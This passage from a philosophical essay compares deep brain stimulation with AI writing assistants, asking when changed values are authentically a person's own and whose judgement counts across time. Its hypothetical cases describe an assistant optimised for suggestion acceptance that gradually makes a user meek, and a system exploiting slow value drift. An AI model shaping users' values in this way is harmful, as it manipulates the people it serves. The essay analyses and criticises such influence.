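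A treatment that ended someone's numerical identity would be a disaster, because the patient would no longer exist to benefit from it. Pugh considers two theories of what numerical identity requires, and deep brain stimulation is very unlikely to end it on either. On the biological theory, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal lives. On Derek Parfit's psychological theory, identity requires a chain of direct connections from one day to the next, such as remembering something, still believing it, or carrying out an intention. The chain holds if each day preserves at least half as many connections as nearly every actual person keeps from day to day. If nearly everyone kept at least 10,000 (an invented figure), a patient would have to keep fewer than 5,000 to break the chain. A patient who gave up the Rolling Stones for Johnny Cash might lose a few dozen.

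A designer therefore can't dismiss a user's earlier objections by claiming that the person who made them is gone. Narrative identity changes much more easily, but that is often no cause for concern, since people also change who they are by having children or leaving a religion. The important question is whether the changed desire or trait is *authentic*, meaning the person's own. Theories differ on what makes it authentic, and two cases help show how.

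In the first case, the tenant with the broken boiler has used her writing assistant for a year and has come to believe that tenants shouldn't make demands of their landlords. She hasn't noticed the change, and she approves of her view when someone asks. This case goes further than anything the autocomplete experiments tested. In the second case, a man with OCD has a stimulator that makes him more cheerful than he has ever been. He knows that the current causes this, is glad of it, and wants to keep the setting.

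### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether the person wants to be moved by it. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, while the other is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, something other than his own will has moved him. Pugh compares him with an elderly Parkinson's patient whose stimulation gave him unwanted sexual urges he couldn't control.

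This test is attractive because it lets the person decide whether a changed preference is their own. If a patient recovers from OCD and welcomes his new confidence, nobody else can tell him that it isn't really his. The test also allows for any amount of change.

But whatever produced the desire may have produced the approval too. A current that makes a man cheerful may also make him approve of being cheerful, and the tenant approves of not making demands partly because she has become someone who doesn't make them. Asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same problem again. Frankfurt accepted this and held that a desire's origin doesn't matter if the person fully identifies with it. This is hard to accept for an embedded system, because a company could then make any influence acceptable by making it thorough enough that the user fully identifies with the resulting desire.

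Approval may also be the wrong thing to measure. De Haan and colleagues point out that coming closer to the person you would like to be is not the same as becoming more yourself. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses a related complaint by Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who wrote about people with mental disorders such as anorexia. Someone trying to work out which of her conflicting desires are really hers gets little help from hearing that they will be whichever ones she endorses after careful reflection, because she wanted to know which were hers in order to decide which to endorse.

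### How the desire arose

Other philosophers look at a desire's history. Under John Christman's original test, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it and wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to that process. The person must also be reasonably rational and able to reflect, and the process must not have damaged that ability.

Alfred Mele supports the historical approach with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value hard work. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight to give her Ann's values. Beth now loves her work as Ann does and approves of loving it. If all that mattered were her present state of mind, her devotion would be as much her own as Ann's. Mele thinks it isn't, because the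 brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and control her values. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change for themselves.

David DeGrazia's account considers both whether a person endorses a preference and how she came to endorse it. As Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu describe his view, a person's project of changing herself is autonomous if she chooses it because she prefers it, she identifies with that preference, and this identification does not result mainly from influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection.

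One objection is that everyone gets their earliest values from parents and surroundings, long before they can assess them. If a value that bypassed a person's judgement could not count as their own, most of what people care about would not count. Defenders can reply that a small child has no settled values to override, and that adults can later review what they were taught. This reply works well for embedded systems, because most of their users already have settled values.

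A more serious difficulty is that the process has changed the person who assesses it. If the tenant learned that a year of apologetic suggestions had made her meek, she might think the assistant had done her a kindness. Christman's requirement that the process leave her ability to reflect intact is meant to deal with this. But she may reason as well as ever from different premises, and then it is unclear whether the process meets the requirement.

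### Fit with settled values

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu prefer a test of coherence, which they develop from Laura Waddell Ekstrom's work on autonomy. On their account, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together and support one another. To value something is to believe that one has reason to pursue it, so values are more stable than moods. A new desire is the person's own if it fits with these values and beliefs, and so is a new value if the person can understand why they adopted it in light of other values they kept throughout.

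Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who changes overnight from a miser into a generous man. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which persuades him only because he already dreads such an end. He gives up one value for the sake of another. He could eventually replace all his values this way, but not all at once, just as sailors rebuilding a raft at sea must stand on some planks while they replace others.

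The coherence test explains why a radical change can be authentic and why momentary approval isn't enough. It also doesn't assume that healthy desires are always the authentic ones. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu accept that someone who has had anorexia for many years may have built a coherent character around staying thin, so the value she places on thinness could be authentically hers. Other writers hold that a value produced by an illness can never be authentic, which gives clear guidance but lets the clinician overrule the patient about who she is.

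The test can't settle every conflict. Some people with anorexia describe two selves, one that wants to recover and one that doesn't, and each may be coherent. A person choosing between them can rely only on the values of one or the other. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu admit they have no easy answer, though the case seems hard for everyone.

Gradual influence is a bigger problem for embedded systems. The tenant's assistant could make her meek through small steps, each of which fits what she believed just before. She has always disliked quarrels, so she softens a sentence. She then thinks of herself as tactful, and later decides that tactful people don't make demands. Each step is as intelligible as Scrooge's conversion, but the ghosts showed him something true about his life, whereas the assistant only offered phrases she was likely to accept. To capture that difference, the coherence test must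 also consider the history of how her preferences changed.

### The story, and who has to accept it

Marya Schechtman holds that people create their identities by telling the story of their lives, and she places two constraints on the story. Under the *articulation constraint*, a person must be able to explain why they act, believe and feel as they do. Under the *reality constraint*, the explanation must fit the basic facts. Her view allows for dramatic change. It also suggests why recovery from an illness can be disorienting, since the illness may have held the story together.

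Schechtman thinks stimulation can threaten identity in this sense. If the current caused a man's new enthusiasms, he can't explain how they grew out of his earlier plans, and it would be false to say that he simply matured. Françoise Baylis replies that his consent to the treatment can explain the change. He can say that he agreed to have an implant and has cared about different things ever since.

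Baylis seems right that this story is acceptable, but it shows how little the articulation constraint rules out. Beth could also explain her devotion to work by saying that the dean had her brainwashed. The reality constraint is more useful in the tenant's case. If the tenant says she has mellowed with age, she leaves out the main cause, and an honest story would have to include the assistant.

In Baylis's view, a person's identity also depends on other people. Someone presents a story about who they are, others accept or reject it, and they reach a temporary balance. Baylis thinks that prejudice against people with disabilities threatens the identity of patients with Parkinson's disease more than brain stimulation does, because it limits which stories others will accept from them.

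Pugh worries that this gives other people too much power. If a patient's new values count as his own only when his family accepts them, his autonomy depends on whether they agree with him about how to live. Much of the point of autonomy is that people may disagree about this and try ways of living that others think foolish.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the “Lens of Agency”*, Goddard instead draws on Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker, who treat autonomy as a set of abilities that people learn and exercise with others, including reflecting on oneself, imagining alternatives and trusting one's own judgement. Goddard is mainly concerned with whether stimulation strengthens or weakens these abilities, not whether it changes the patient's personality. She objects to endorsement tests because they ignore how society shapes what people approve of, and because they treat inner conflict as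 a failure of autonomy when it is a normal part of life.

This is a good way to judge a device over several years, but it is less helpful for judging a single preference, because the tenant might keep all her abilities and still have acquired this belief without using them.

### The true self and the feeling of being oneself

Patients often talk of finding or losing a true self. In *Deep brain stimulation, continuity over time, and the true self*, Nyholm and O'Neill argue that philosophers miss something if they ask only whether a patient's life story continues. A woman who has had OCD for decades might continue her story best by keeping her compulsions, yet it is natural to think her real self would be better off without them. Nyholm and O'Neill think that what she values largely determines which traits belong to her true self. In a reply to Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, they agree that people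 partly discover and partly create their true selves.

The main objection comes from psychology. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu cite a review by George Newman and colleagues, which found that people tend to see good traits, especially morally good ones, as part of the true self, both in themselves and in others. So when a patient's wife and his doctor disagree about whether his new confidence is the real him, they may simply disagree about whether it is good. If a device asked its users whether a change had brought out their true selves, their answers would largely reflect whether they liked the change.

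*Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) avoids the question of whether a true self exists by treating authenticity as a feeling, which people express by saying they feel like themselves, and alienation as its opposite. Some critics reply that feeling authentic is the same as feeling good, but Kraemer points out that a person can feel one without the other. Pugh describes supporting evidence from Gilbert's interviews with Parkinson's patients. Some felt estranged from themselves because stimulation had changed them for the worse and left them powerless, while for others the sudden change restored parts of themselves they had lost to the disease.

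In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), Kraemer argues that authenticity can also conflict with autonomy, by which she means the competence to make decisions. She discusses a patient whose stimulation made him less alienated but also less competent. His doctors might be unable to respect both his competence and his authenticity, because he reasons better in one state and feels more like himself in the other.

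*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) replies that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. On that view, the problem Kraemer found is that competence is treated as the whole of autonomy, not that two principles conflict. The dispute is partly about words, but either way a test of competence alone is inadequate, because a patient can understand the facts, weigh them sensibly and state a clear choice even when the stimulation produced the values he weighs them with.

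The tenant is competent and feels entirely like herself, so neither a measure of competence nor a measure of whether she feels like herself would detect that anything had happened to her.

### The same two people under every test

| Test | The tenant's new belief | The patient's wish to stay cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Hers, because she approves of it | His, because he approves of it |
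| History (Christman, Mele) | Not hers, if she would have resisted the assistant's influence had she noticed it | His, to the extent that he agreed to a change of mood |
| Coherence (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu) | Not hers, if she still thinks her friends should stand up to their landlords | His, if it fits what he cared about before, such as being good company for his children |
| Narrative (Schechtman) | Not hers as long as she puts it down to age | Doubtful, though Baylis would accept his consent as an explanation |
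| Acceptance by others (Baylis) | Hers, if her friends accept her as someone who doesn't make demands | Unsettled, if his wife doesn't accept the man he says he has become |
| Skills (Goddard) | A concern if she has stopped trusting her own complaints | A concern if he can no longer take bad news seriously |
| True self (Nyholm and O'Neill) | Depends on whether she values peace or standing up for herself | Depends on whether he values cheerfulness or a mood that follows events |

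Endorsement is the only test that both the man with electrodes in his brain and the woman who read grey text clearly pass, and it is also the easiest to build into a product. Many people would be surprised that the historical test favours the man, since the woman only read text. It does so because he knew that a device would act on him and agreed to it, while she thought she was getting help with her typing.

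But if he agreed to treatment for his compulsions and the cheerfulness was a side effect, he consented to the risk of a change in mood, not to this particular mood. His later approval can't supply the missing consent, because he gives it while the current is on.

How much these verdicts matter depends on what has changed. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu distinguish a person's traits from their values. The Parkinson's patient with unwanted urges had acquired an alien trait, but he could still judge it by his own values and decide whether better movement was worth it. Apathy is more worrying, because an apathetic patient may ask to continue the treatment only because he no longer cares what else it is doing to him. When a device changes the values its user judges it by, the user's decision to keep it is much weaker evidence that it serves them well.

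By this standard, the cheerful patient may have less to worry about than it seems, if he still wants the same things for his family and work. Pugh takes some comfort from de Haan and colleagues' interviews, in which people with OCD reported new behaviour but apparently not new basic values. The evidence is thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten were interview studies and only two reported quantitative data.

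The tenant's new belief is a value, and it affects how she judges the assistant. A year ago she would have found its suggestions too weak, but now they seem about right to her.

### Legitimate change

The same question has arisen in AI alignment, where Nora Ammann calls it the *value change problem*. Ammann starts from the premise that people's values change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not. AI systems increasingly influence which changes happen, so their designers need some way to tell which are legitimate. In Ammann's view, legitimacy depends more on the process of change than on the resulting values, and specifically on how far people direct the change themselves and remain able to question or resist it.

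This combines the historical test with Goddard's concern for skills. Ammann adds that a system can go wrong by preventing legitimate changes, as well as by causing illegitimate ones as the tenant's assistant did. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who take a music class because they hope to come to love music they can't yet appreciate. An assistant that served such a student's present tastes would keep playing her what she already likes. This would hinder her attempt to learn to love other music, even though it wouldn't manipulate her.

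The second danger counts against the most cautious rules in Carroll and colleagues' list. Constrained real-time reward, for example, would block the student's change even if she bought the system for that purpose. A rule based on legitimacy could allow the change, because she sought it and can give it up. But legitimacy is a matter of degree, and no one has yet turned it into a quantity a system could calculate.

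### Teaching, therapy, persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. That definition fits the tenant, who didn't notice what was happening. But the autocomplete experiments suggest that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since warning people about the assistant's bias didn't reduce its effect. If it did have to be hidden, a company could stop manipulating its users by adding a notice and changing nothing else.

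Michael Klenk's account fits these systems better. He defines *manipulation* as influence by someone who aims at an effect on another person and doesn't care whether the method helps that person see what reasons they have. It doesn't require a lie or any wish to harm. An assistant tuned for acceptance fits this definition fairly well, because its makers chose a score that rises when the tenant presses the key, whether or not the phrase gives her a reason to believe anything. The definition may be too broad, since it also covers cheerful music in shops. One can accept that breadth and judge how serious manipulation is by what it changes.

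Teaching, therapy and honest persuasion can change people profoundly without being manipulation in this sense. A good teacher chooses examples because they help students understand, and wants students to be able to find mistakes in the lesson. A therapist may use methods that work on feelings more than on reasons, but the patient has asked for help with a particular problem and can question the method or stop coming. An honest persuader presents a claim as their own, so you can consider what they know and want.

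These protections weaken when a system supplies the thought itself. A therapist might suggest to a patient that her mother had been doing her best. Writing that sentence in the patient's diary, in the patient's handwriting, would be a different kind of act, even if the sentence were true. The patient would have no reason to ask whether she believed it, because it would look like something she already thought. A writing assistant does something similar when it finishes a sentence that begins "I feel". The writer sees the suggested words in grey, but once she accepts them they look like all the others.

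A brain stimulator gives its user no reasons, so it can't persuade him, but it isn't necessarily manipulating him either. If the patient asked for a change of mood and understood how the stimulator would produce it, the doctor has respected his reasons by acting on them. Consent makes stimulation legitimate in roughly the way open argument makes persuasion legitimate, but only for the kinds of change the patient had in mind. If the device also learned to make him less likely to complain about it, it would be manipulating him, even if he had willingly accepted the electrodes.

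This definition separates Bob from Diana only if their two systems choose what to do in different ways. If Diana's trainer nudges her because she will have more energy afterwards, and tells her so, it gives her a reason she can check. If it tries out messages until one gets her off the sofa, it treats her much as the recommender treats Bob, although she ends up healthier. One may still think the result justifies the method, but that is a judgement about her interests, not about whether the new preference is her own.

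### What a system could check

Endorsement is the easiest test to apply, since the system only has to ask. The answer is more informative if the user knows how the change came about. A tenant asked "Are you happy with how you write to your landlord?" is likely to say yes. It would be better to tell her first that her letters contained two apologies each last spring and now contain seven, five of which began as suggestions from the system.

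Software can apply the historical test more easily than people can. Few people can say where their opinions came from, but an assistant can record what it offered, what the user accepted and what she wrote before it intervened. This record doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the change, because she might have softened anyway. The system could estimate their effect by switching itself off for some letters at random. This comparison would miss any change that had already carried over into the letters she wrote alone, so the system would also need samples from before she started using it.

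The system should also ask her which influences she would reject before those influences begin. She might say in January that she welcomes corrections to her grammar but doesn't want help deciding how firm to be. How far such a statement should bind her later is a separate problem.

To test for coherence, an assistant would compare a new preference with what the user has said and done over months or years. It might find that the tenant urges her brother to complain about his landlord while she apologises to her own. That would be a good reason to ask her about the difference, but not to correct her, since people are often inconsistent and sometimes about to change their minds. The test also requires a large and intimate record, part of which the assistant wrote. Her own words from before she had the assistant, or from places where it doesn't operate, are better evidence.

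Narrative tests are easy to spoil. A system could ask the tenant to explain in writing why her views have changed, but if the assistant is on, it will offer her an explanation. She would then satisfy the articulation constraint with a story from the same assistant whose influence she was trying to explain. A system could check the reality constraint more reliably by comparing her account with its record and pointing out what she has left out.

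Baylis's test would require asking the user's family and friends, which many users would reasonably refuse. A system could measure some of the skills that matter to Goddard, for example by tracking whether the user still rejects suggestions, starts her own sentences and considers alternatives. Nobody knows how to measure a true self independently of what the person or someone else values.

For a stimulator, the most promising check relies on doctors being able to turn it down. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that stimulation can affect both whether a patient is able to decide at all and which treatment he chooses if he is. They argue that doctors should use the treatment's reversibility to obtain more authentic preferences. If the cheerful patient wants the same setting with the current on and with it off, the current is unlikely to be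 the only source of his wish. If his answers differ, the device is influencing his preference, but the comparison doesn't show which answer to follow.

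## Whose judgement counts when earlier and later selves disagree

Sometimes two conflicting wishes both pass every test of authenticity. Suppose a tenant tells her writing assistant in January to keep her letters to the landlord firm. That autumn, a friend falls ill after a long dispute with a landlord, and the tenant decides, without any influence from the assistant, that she would rather live quietly than win. She was sincere both times, so asking which wish is really hers won't settle what the assistant should do.

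### Deciding now, and binding oneself

Most people would say that a user can change a setting she chose earlier. On this view, her present self decides because she is the one who has to act. Similarly, Meier and D'Sa note that under the law of England and Wales, an earlier decision about medical treatment does not bind a patient who is able to make a new one.

Always following a person's present preference can serve them badly when they face temptation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who at one o'clock would like five minutes on social media, and would rather have none than thirty. Once he has logged on he will want thirty, and afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. If he follows his present preference each time, he will spend thirty minutes, which he ranked last beforehand and will rank last again afterwards. He could foresee this and stay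 off altogether, but that is only his second choice, and to get his first he needs an app that cuts him off after five minutes.

Philosophers call such an arrangement a *Ulysses contract*, after Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone with bipolar disorder might make one while well, authorising doctors to treat a future manic episode even if the patient refuses at the time. An *advance directive* also records a decision for later, but usually takes effect only once the person can no longer decide. Alice wanted a Ulysses contract with her assistant when she asked it to refuse her later requests for fast food.

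Many theorists hold that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces that person's autonomy. Pettigrew points out that the app does this to the man at five past one. Whether it makes him less autonomous depends on whether autonomy belongs to the self that exists at a given moment or to the whole person, who governs himself by installing the app. Pettigrew also rejects the more extreme view that a rational person picks the best plan and then sticks to it whatever happens. On that view, anyone who had made a plan for a whole life could never act on a new preference.

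Alice's contract is fairly easy to defend because her craving passes in about an hour, and tomorrow she will agree with what she said this morning. The tenant's taste for quiet may last the rest of her life, and if it does, no later self will be glad that the assistant held her to what she wanted in January. Delaying changes to the setting by a day could separate the two cases tolerably well, because most cravings would pass before the change took effect, and the wait would barely trouble someone who had changed her mind.

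Dementia is a much harder case, because the later state lasts and the person in it can't review the earlier decision. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a woman who, while well, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has it, and is cheerful. Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the document, since it expressed her view of what made her life worthwhile. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that they should protect the woman as she is now, who enjoys her days and no longer holds that view. A memory aid could raise a milder version of this dispute every day if its wearer wrote its instructions ten years ago.

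### When the later self knows more

The later self has usually seen more, which is a reason to defer to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some choices, nobody can get the later self's knowledge in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about. Falling in love for the first time does both. Effective treatment probably does too for someone who has had OCD since childhood. Before treatment, he can't know what a day without compulsions is like, and he may want different things after a few hundred such days.

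Ordinary decision theory offers him little help, since it requires him to put a value on each outcome. Paul suggests that people can choose partly for the sake of discovery. In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul finds value in learning how one responds to a choice, even when it makes life harder. That is a reason to try something new, but it gives little guidance about what to try, because people also learn how they respond from disastrous choices.

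Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that people facing such a choice compare the wrong things when they tell themselves, as they often do, that they will be glad they did it. He illustrates this with two pills. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. Pill B makes you hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. After pill B you would be glad you had the chocolate rather than the sorbet, while after pill A you would wish you had the chocolate. Pill A is still plainly the better choice, since you end up eating something you love rather than something you hate.

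In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) reaches a similar conclusion about someone who knows they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Bykvist holds that you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, not by how you would feel about it while leading the other. Suppose that if married you would rate marriage 6 and single life 8, and if single you would rate single life 3 and marriage 5. On this view, you should compare 6 with 3 and marry, although you will envy your single friends.

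This view is persuasive as advice to someone choosing for themselves. As a target for a machine, it has the same problem as real-time reward, since it favours turning the user into whoever is easiest to please. Someone considering marriage has little power to choose what they will enjoy, but a brain stimulator or a well-trained assistant may have considerable power over what its user will enjoy.

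### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew's own answer is that the present self should decide on behalf of all the others. A person resembles a company whose chief executive changes over the years, and the current one owes some consideration to predecessors and successors. The rule for an action *a* whose outcome is certain is:

U(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how highly the self at time i rates the outcome if the person does *a*, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person calculates the weighted sum of the ratings for each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability they now assign to that outcome, and adds the results. Only the ratings need averaging across selves. The person can use their present probabilities because evidence about what they will later believe should already have influenced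 their present beliefs, but learning that they will later love something doesn't make them love it now.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. Conservation suits her better now because it gives her a little more freedom. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, as recruits tend to, and policing will then suit her slightly better than conservation would have. In invented ratings, she now gives conservation 6 and policing 4. As a conservation officer she would still give conservation 6, but as a police officer she would give policing 7.

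| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Conservation | Police | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 4.6 | Conservation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Conservation |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.4 | Police |

The choice changes when the weight on Aneri's present self falls below one third, although she and the jobs are the same in every row.

Whether past selves should get any weight is more controversial. Derek Parfit wrote that as a young man he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base any decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least where the earlier self made sacrifices. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and to study,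 so that she could support herself while playing in a band. She now cares only about physics, and has a university place thanks to that studying. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her earlier ambition some weight, just as someone might consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who had worked to pay for the family's education.

If this is right, the tenant's earlier self also has some claim on her, provided that self spent her weekends photographing damp and the tenant now benefits from the photographs. The claim seems small, because ignoring a grandmother's wishes can be ungrateful partly because she is another person, and it is less clear that one can be ungrateful to oneself.

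The weights are the weak point. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs and values. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that this offers much practical guidance. Suppose Fernando can sign up now, irrevocably, to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours his present self, so he should sign. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because that self's values are morally better, and notes that the formula allows this as easily as the opposite.

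Under weighting by closeness, the more an embedded system changes its user's values, the less the changed user's approval counts. The system would therefore gain little from a sudden conversion like Bob's, an advantage that Pettigrew did not design the weighting to provide. But the system could still gain from a slow conversion if it recalculated the weights every month from the user's current values. Each new self would be close to the last, so the system could move the tenant far from the values they held in January without their approval ever being heavily discounted.

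### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists and lawyers have debated a version of this question about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017), Sunstein concedes that this standard is ambiguous and distinguishes three kinds of case.

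The standard works well for people who already have a clear preference, such as a man with heart disease who wants to take his pills, forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. It also works well for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could stop and does so after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. But sometimes the nudge creates the preference. Mary, for example, prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in by default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with generous cover. In such cases Sunstein would ask directly which plan is better for her welfare, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The standard would still rule out a default that Mary came to hate.

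Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein move between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". The first is what people would choose with full information, attention and self-control. This covers many nudges, but an expert then supplies the judgement. A man who has eaten fatty food for years, sincerely believing it is a sensible diet, does not by his own judgement want to be steered away from it. The second is what people endorse even while they fail to act on it, which covers only those who admit to weakness of will. Sugden adds that the first meaning assumes an inner rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside an error-prone shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. A person who made no mistakes might still choose a dish because it was at the front of the counter.

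Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people admit to weakness of will. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden replied that even a very small problem would justify a yes, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He proposed counting how many people use devices that constrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers were locking about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button", or roughly one account in 900. Many gamblers have no problem, however, and some of those who do may never press the button.

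Sugden's best point concerns Thomas, a patient who can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses what he would lose without it, so he agrees and is content. In Sunstein's telling, he would have been just as content to refuse if the doctor had stressed the risks. Sugden imagines Thomas looking at a medical website shortly before surgery, finding the risks described first, and wishing he had said no. His judgement depends on its context, so nobody can use it to decide which context to put him in. The same problem arises when a writing assistant asks the tenant whether she is happy with a sentence she has just accepted, because the suggestion is part of the context in which she answers.

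Thoma (2020) defends a choice-based approach against Sugden, arguing that a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel is defensible if one rethinks its foundations. Roughly, their framework counts one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when both are available, whatever the context. It doesn't require an inner agent, but it also doesn't rank Mary's two plans, much as Carroll and colleagues' cautious objective often permits only inaction.

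The standard fails when an intervention changes the person doing the judging. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that it gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people may be happy with their choice either way. Pettigrew gives a more troubling example, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child, although he is firmly against it. He gives in and comes to love the child. When he later learns everything the government did, he says he is glad. Whether the government wronged or helped him therefore depends on whether the standard uses his earlier or his later judgement.

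### Asking with the current on and off

When a patient has a brain stimulator, doctors can sometimes consult both the earlier and the later self. Meier and D'Sa have worked out a procedure for patients with an implant who face a medical decision, such as whether to have an operation for another illness. They start from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. Under the Act, patients lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. They may still have capacity for a simpler decision.

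Stimulation can have a *threshold effect*, which gives a patient the ability to decide or takes it away. One of Meier and D'Sa's invented patients has epilepsy, and without stimulation her seizures stop her from weighing complicated choices. Stimulation can also have a *supra-threshold effect*, where the patient is able to decide with or without it but chooses differently. Another patient has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer, and her stimulator lowers her mood. When it is on, she chooses a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place, but when it is off, she feels able to face a harder one that might remove it.

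The procedure goes as follows.

1. If the patient lacks capacity, the clinician switches the stimulator to the other state, waits for the effect and assesses capacity again.
2. Once the patient has capacity, the clinician records the decision and offers to ask again in the other state.
3. They wait for the earlier state to wear off, which can take up to a few hours, and the patient decides a second time.
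4. If the two answers match, the decision stands. If not, there is an *on/off discrepancy*, and the clinician needs a way to handle it.

A patient with capacity may decline the second round and still keep the right to decide. Meier and D'Sa also want doctors to explain before implantation that the device might affect later decisions, and to repeat this explanation whenever they seek consent to something new.

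Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) tested the same Parkinson's patients under different treatments and found that brain stimulation lowered the amount of evidence they needed before choosing, which made their choices fast but inconsistent. If a patient's answers vary from hour to hour under the same stimulation, one answer with it on and one with it off may differ by chance. For a serious decision, it would be worth asking the patient more than once in each state.

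Meier and D'Sa offer five strategies for a genuine discrepancy.

| Strategy | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer from the patient's usual state | It fits how the patient lives, and probably how they will feel about the result | A later change in settings may bring back other preferences |
| Follow the latest answer | It allows the most time for reflection and new information, and is how clinics usually work | It is a snapshot, possibly from a state the patient is rarely in |
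| Follow the earliest answer | It often comes from the usual state | It allows the least time to think, depends on when the illness happened to appear, and would need a change in the law |
| Confront the patient with their reasons from the other state | It gives the most detailed picture, and may produce agreement | It takes a lot of time, and the patient has no neutral state from which to judge |
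| Redesign the treatment options until the answers agree | It removes the conflict | Medicine may offer no such option, or the patient may be left with no real choice |

In a careful confrontation, the clinician writes down the patient's reasons word for word, changes the patient's state, and asks for a new decision with new reasons before showing the patient the old ones. To be fair to both states, the clinician then has to switch the patient back to the first state and ask for a response to the reasons given in the second. The patient will remember the earlier conversation, and often can't separate the effect of the electrical current from their own thinking. The clinician could try to judge which answer fits the patient's life better, but seldom knows enough about it. A relative might know enough, if the patient agrees to involve one.

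Meier and D'Sa decline to rank the strategies because ranking them would require a theory of authenticity, and the device may by now be part of who the patient is. Redesign still seems the sensible strategy to try first, because it is the only one that doesn't require anyone to overrule either of the patient's answers.

### The man who chose the ward

The 62-year-old who chose to be manic but mobile rather than lucid but bedridden is an awkward test for this procedure, because he used his one competent decision to choose a state in which he could not make another. He was competent to decide only with the stimulator off, so the discrepancy was a threshold effect. Meier and D'Sa's first step therefore leads to what his doctors did, and their five strategies don't apply because there was only one competent answer.

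Suppose he had been competent in both states and had demanded to leave the ward while manic. He could leave under the first strategy, because the manic state was now his usual one, and also under a rule of following his latest answer. Under a rule of following his earliest answer, he would have to stay. Confrontation would mean reading him his own lucid explanation of why he had accepted the ward, which he might well laugh off. Redesign might mean a sheltered flat with someone else in charge of his bank account, which perhaps both versions of him could have accepted.

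Bykvist's rule would compare how the man feels about the ward when manic with how he feels about the nursing home when lucid. The rule might well support his choice, but only because mania can make almost any life feel good.

The arrangement amounts to a Ulysses contract with no end date. His doctors could set one by, for example, switching the stimulator off once a year and asking him again. He would have some hours of severe symptoms each time, and he should be able to refuse the review in advance. Without a review like this, he is bound for the rest of his life by a choice he made on one afternoon.

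Cross-checking works less well when the implant treats a psychiatric illness. Meier and D'Sa warn that switching off the implant may then cause extreme distress or danger. This makes the method especially hard for doctors to use with people who have OCD, whose wishes the stimulation is meant to change.

### Switching off a writing assistant

Software is easier to switch off than an electrode, and losing the grey text doesn't cause seizures.

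1. Before she gets the assistant, she writes some letters without it, and notes in a line what she wants from each recipient.
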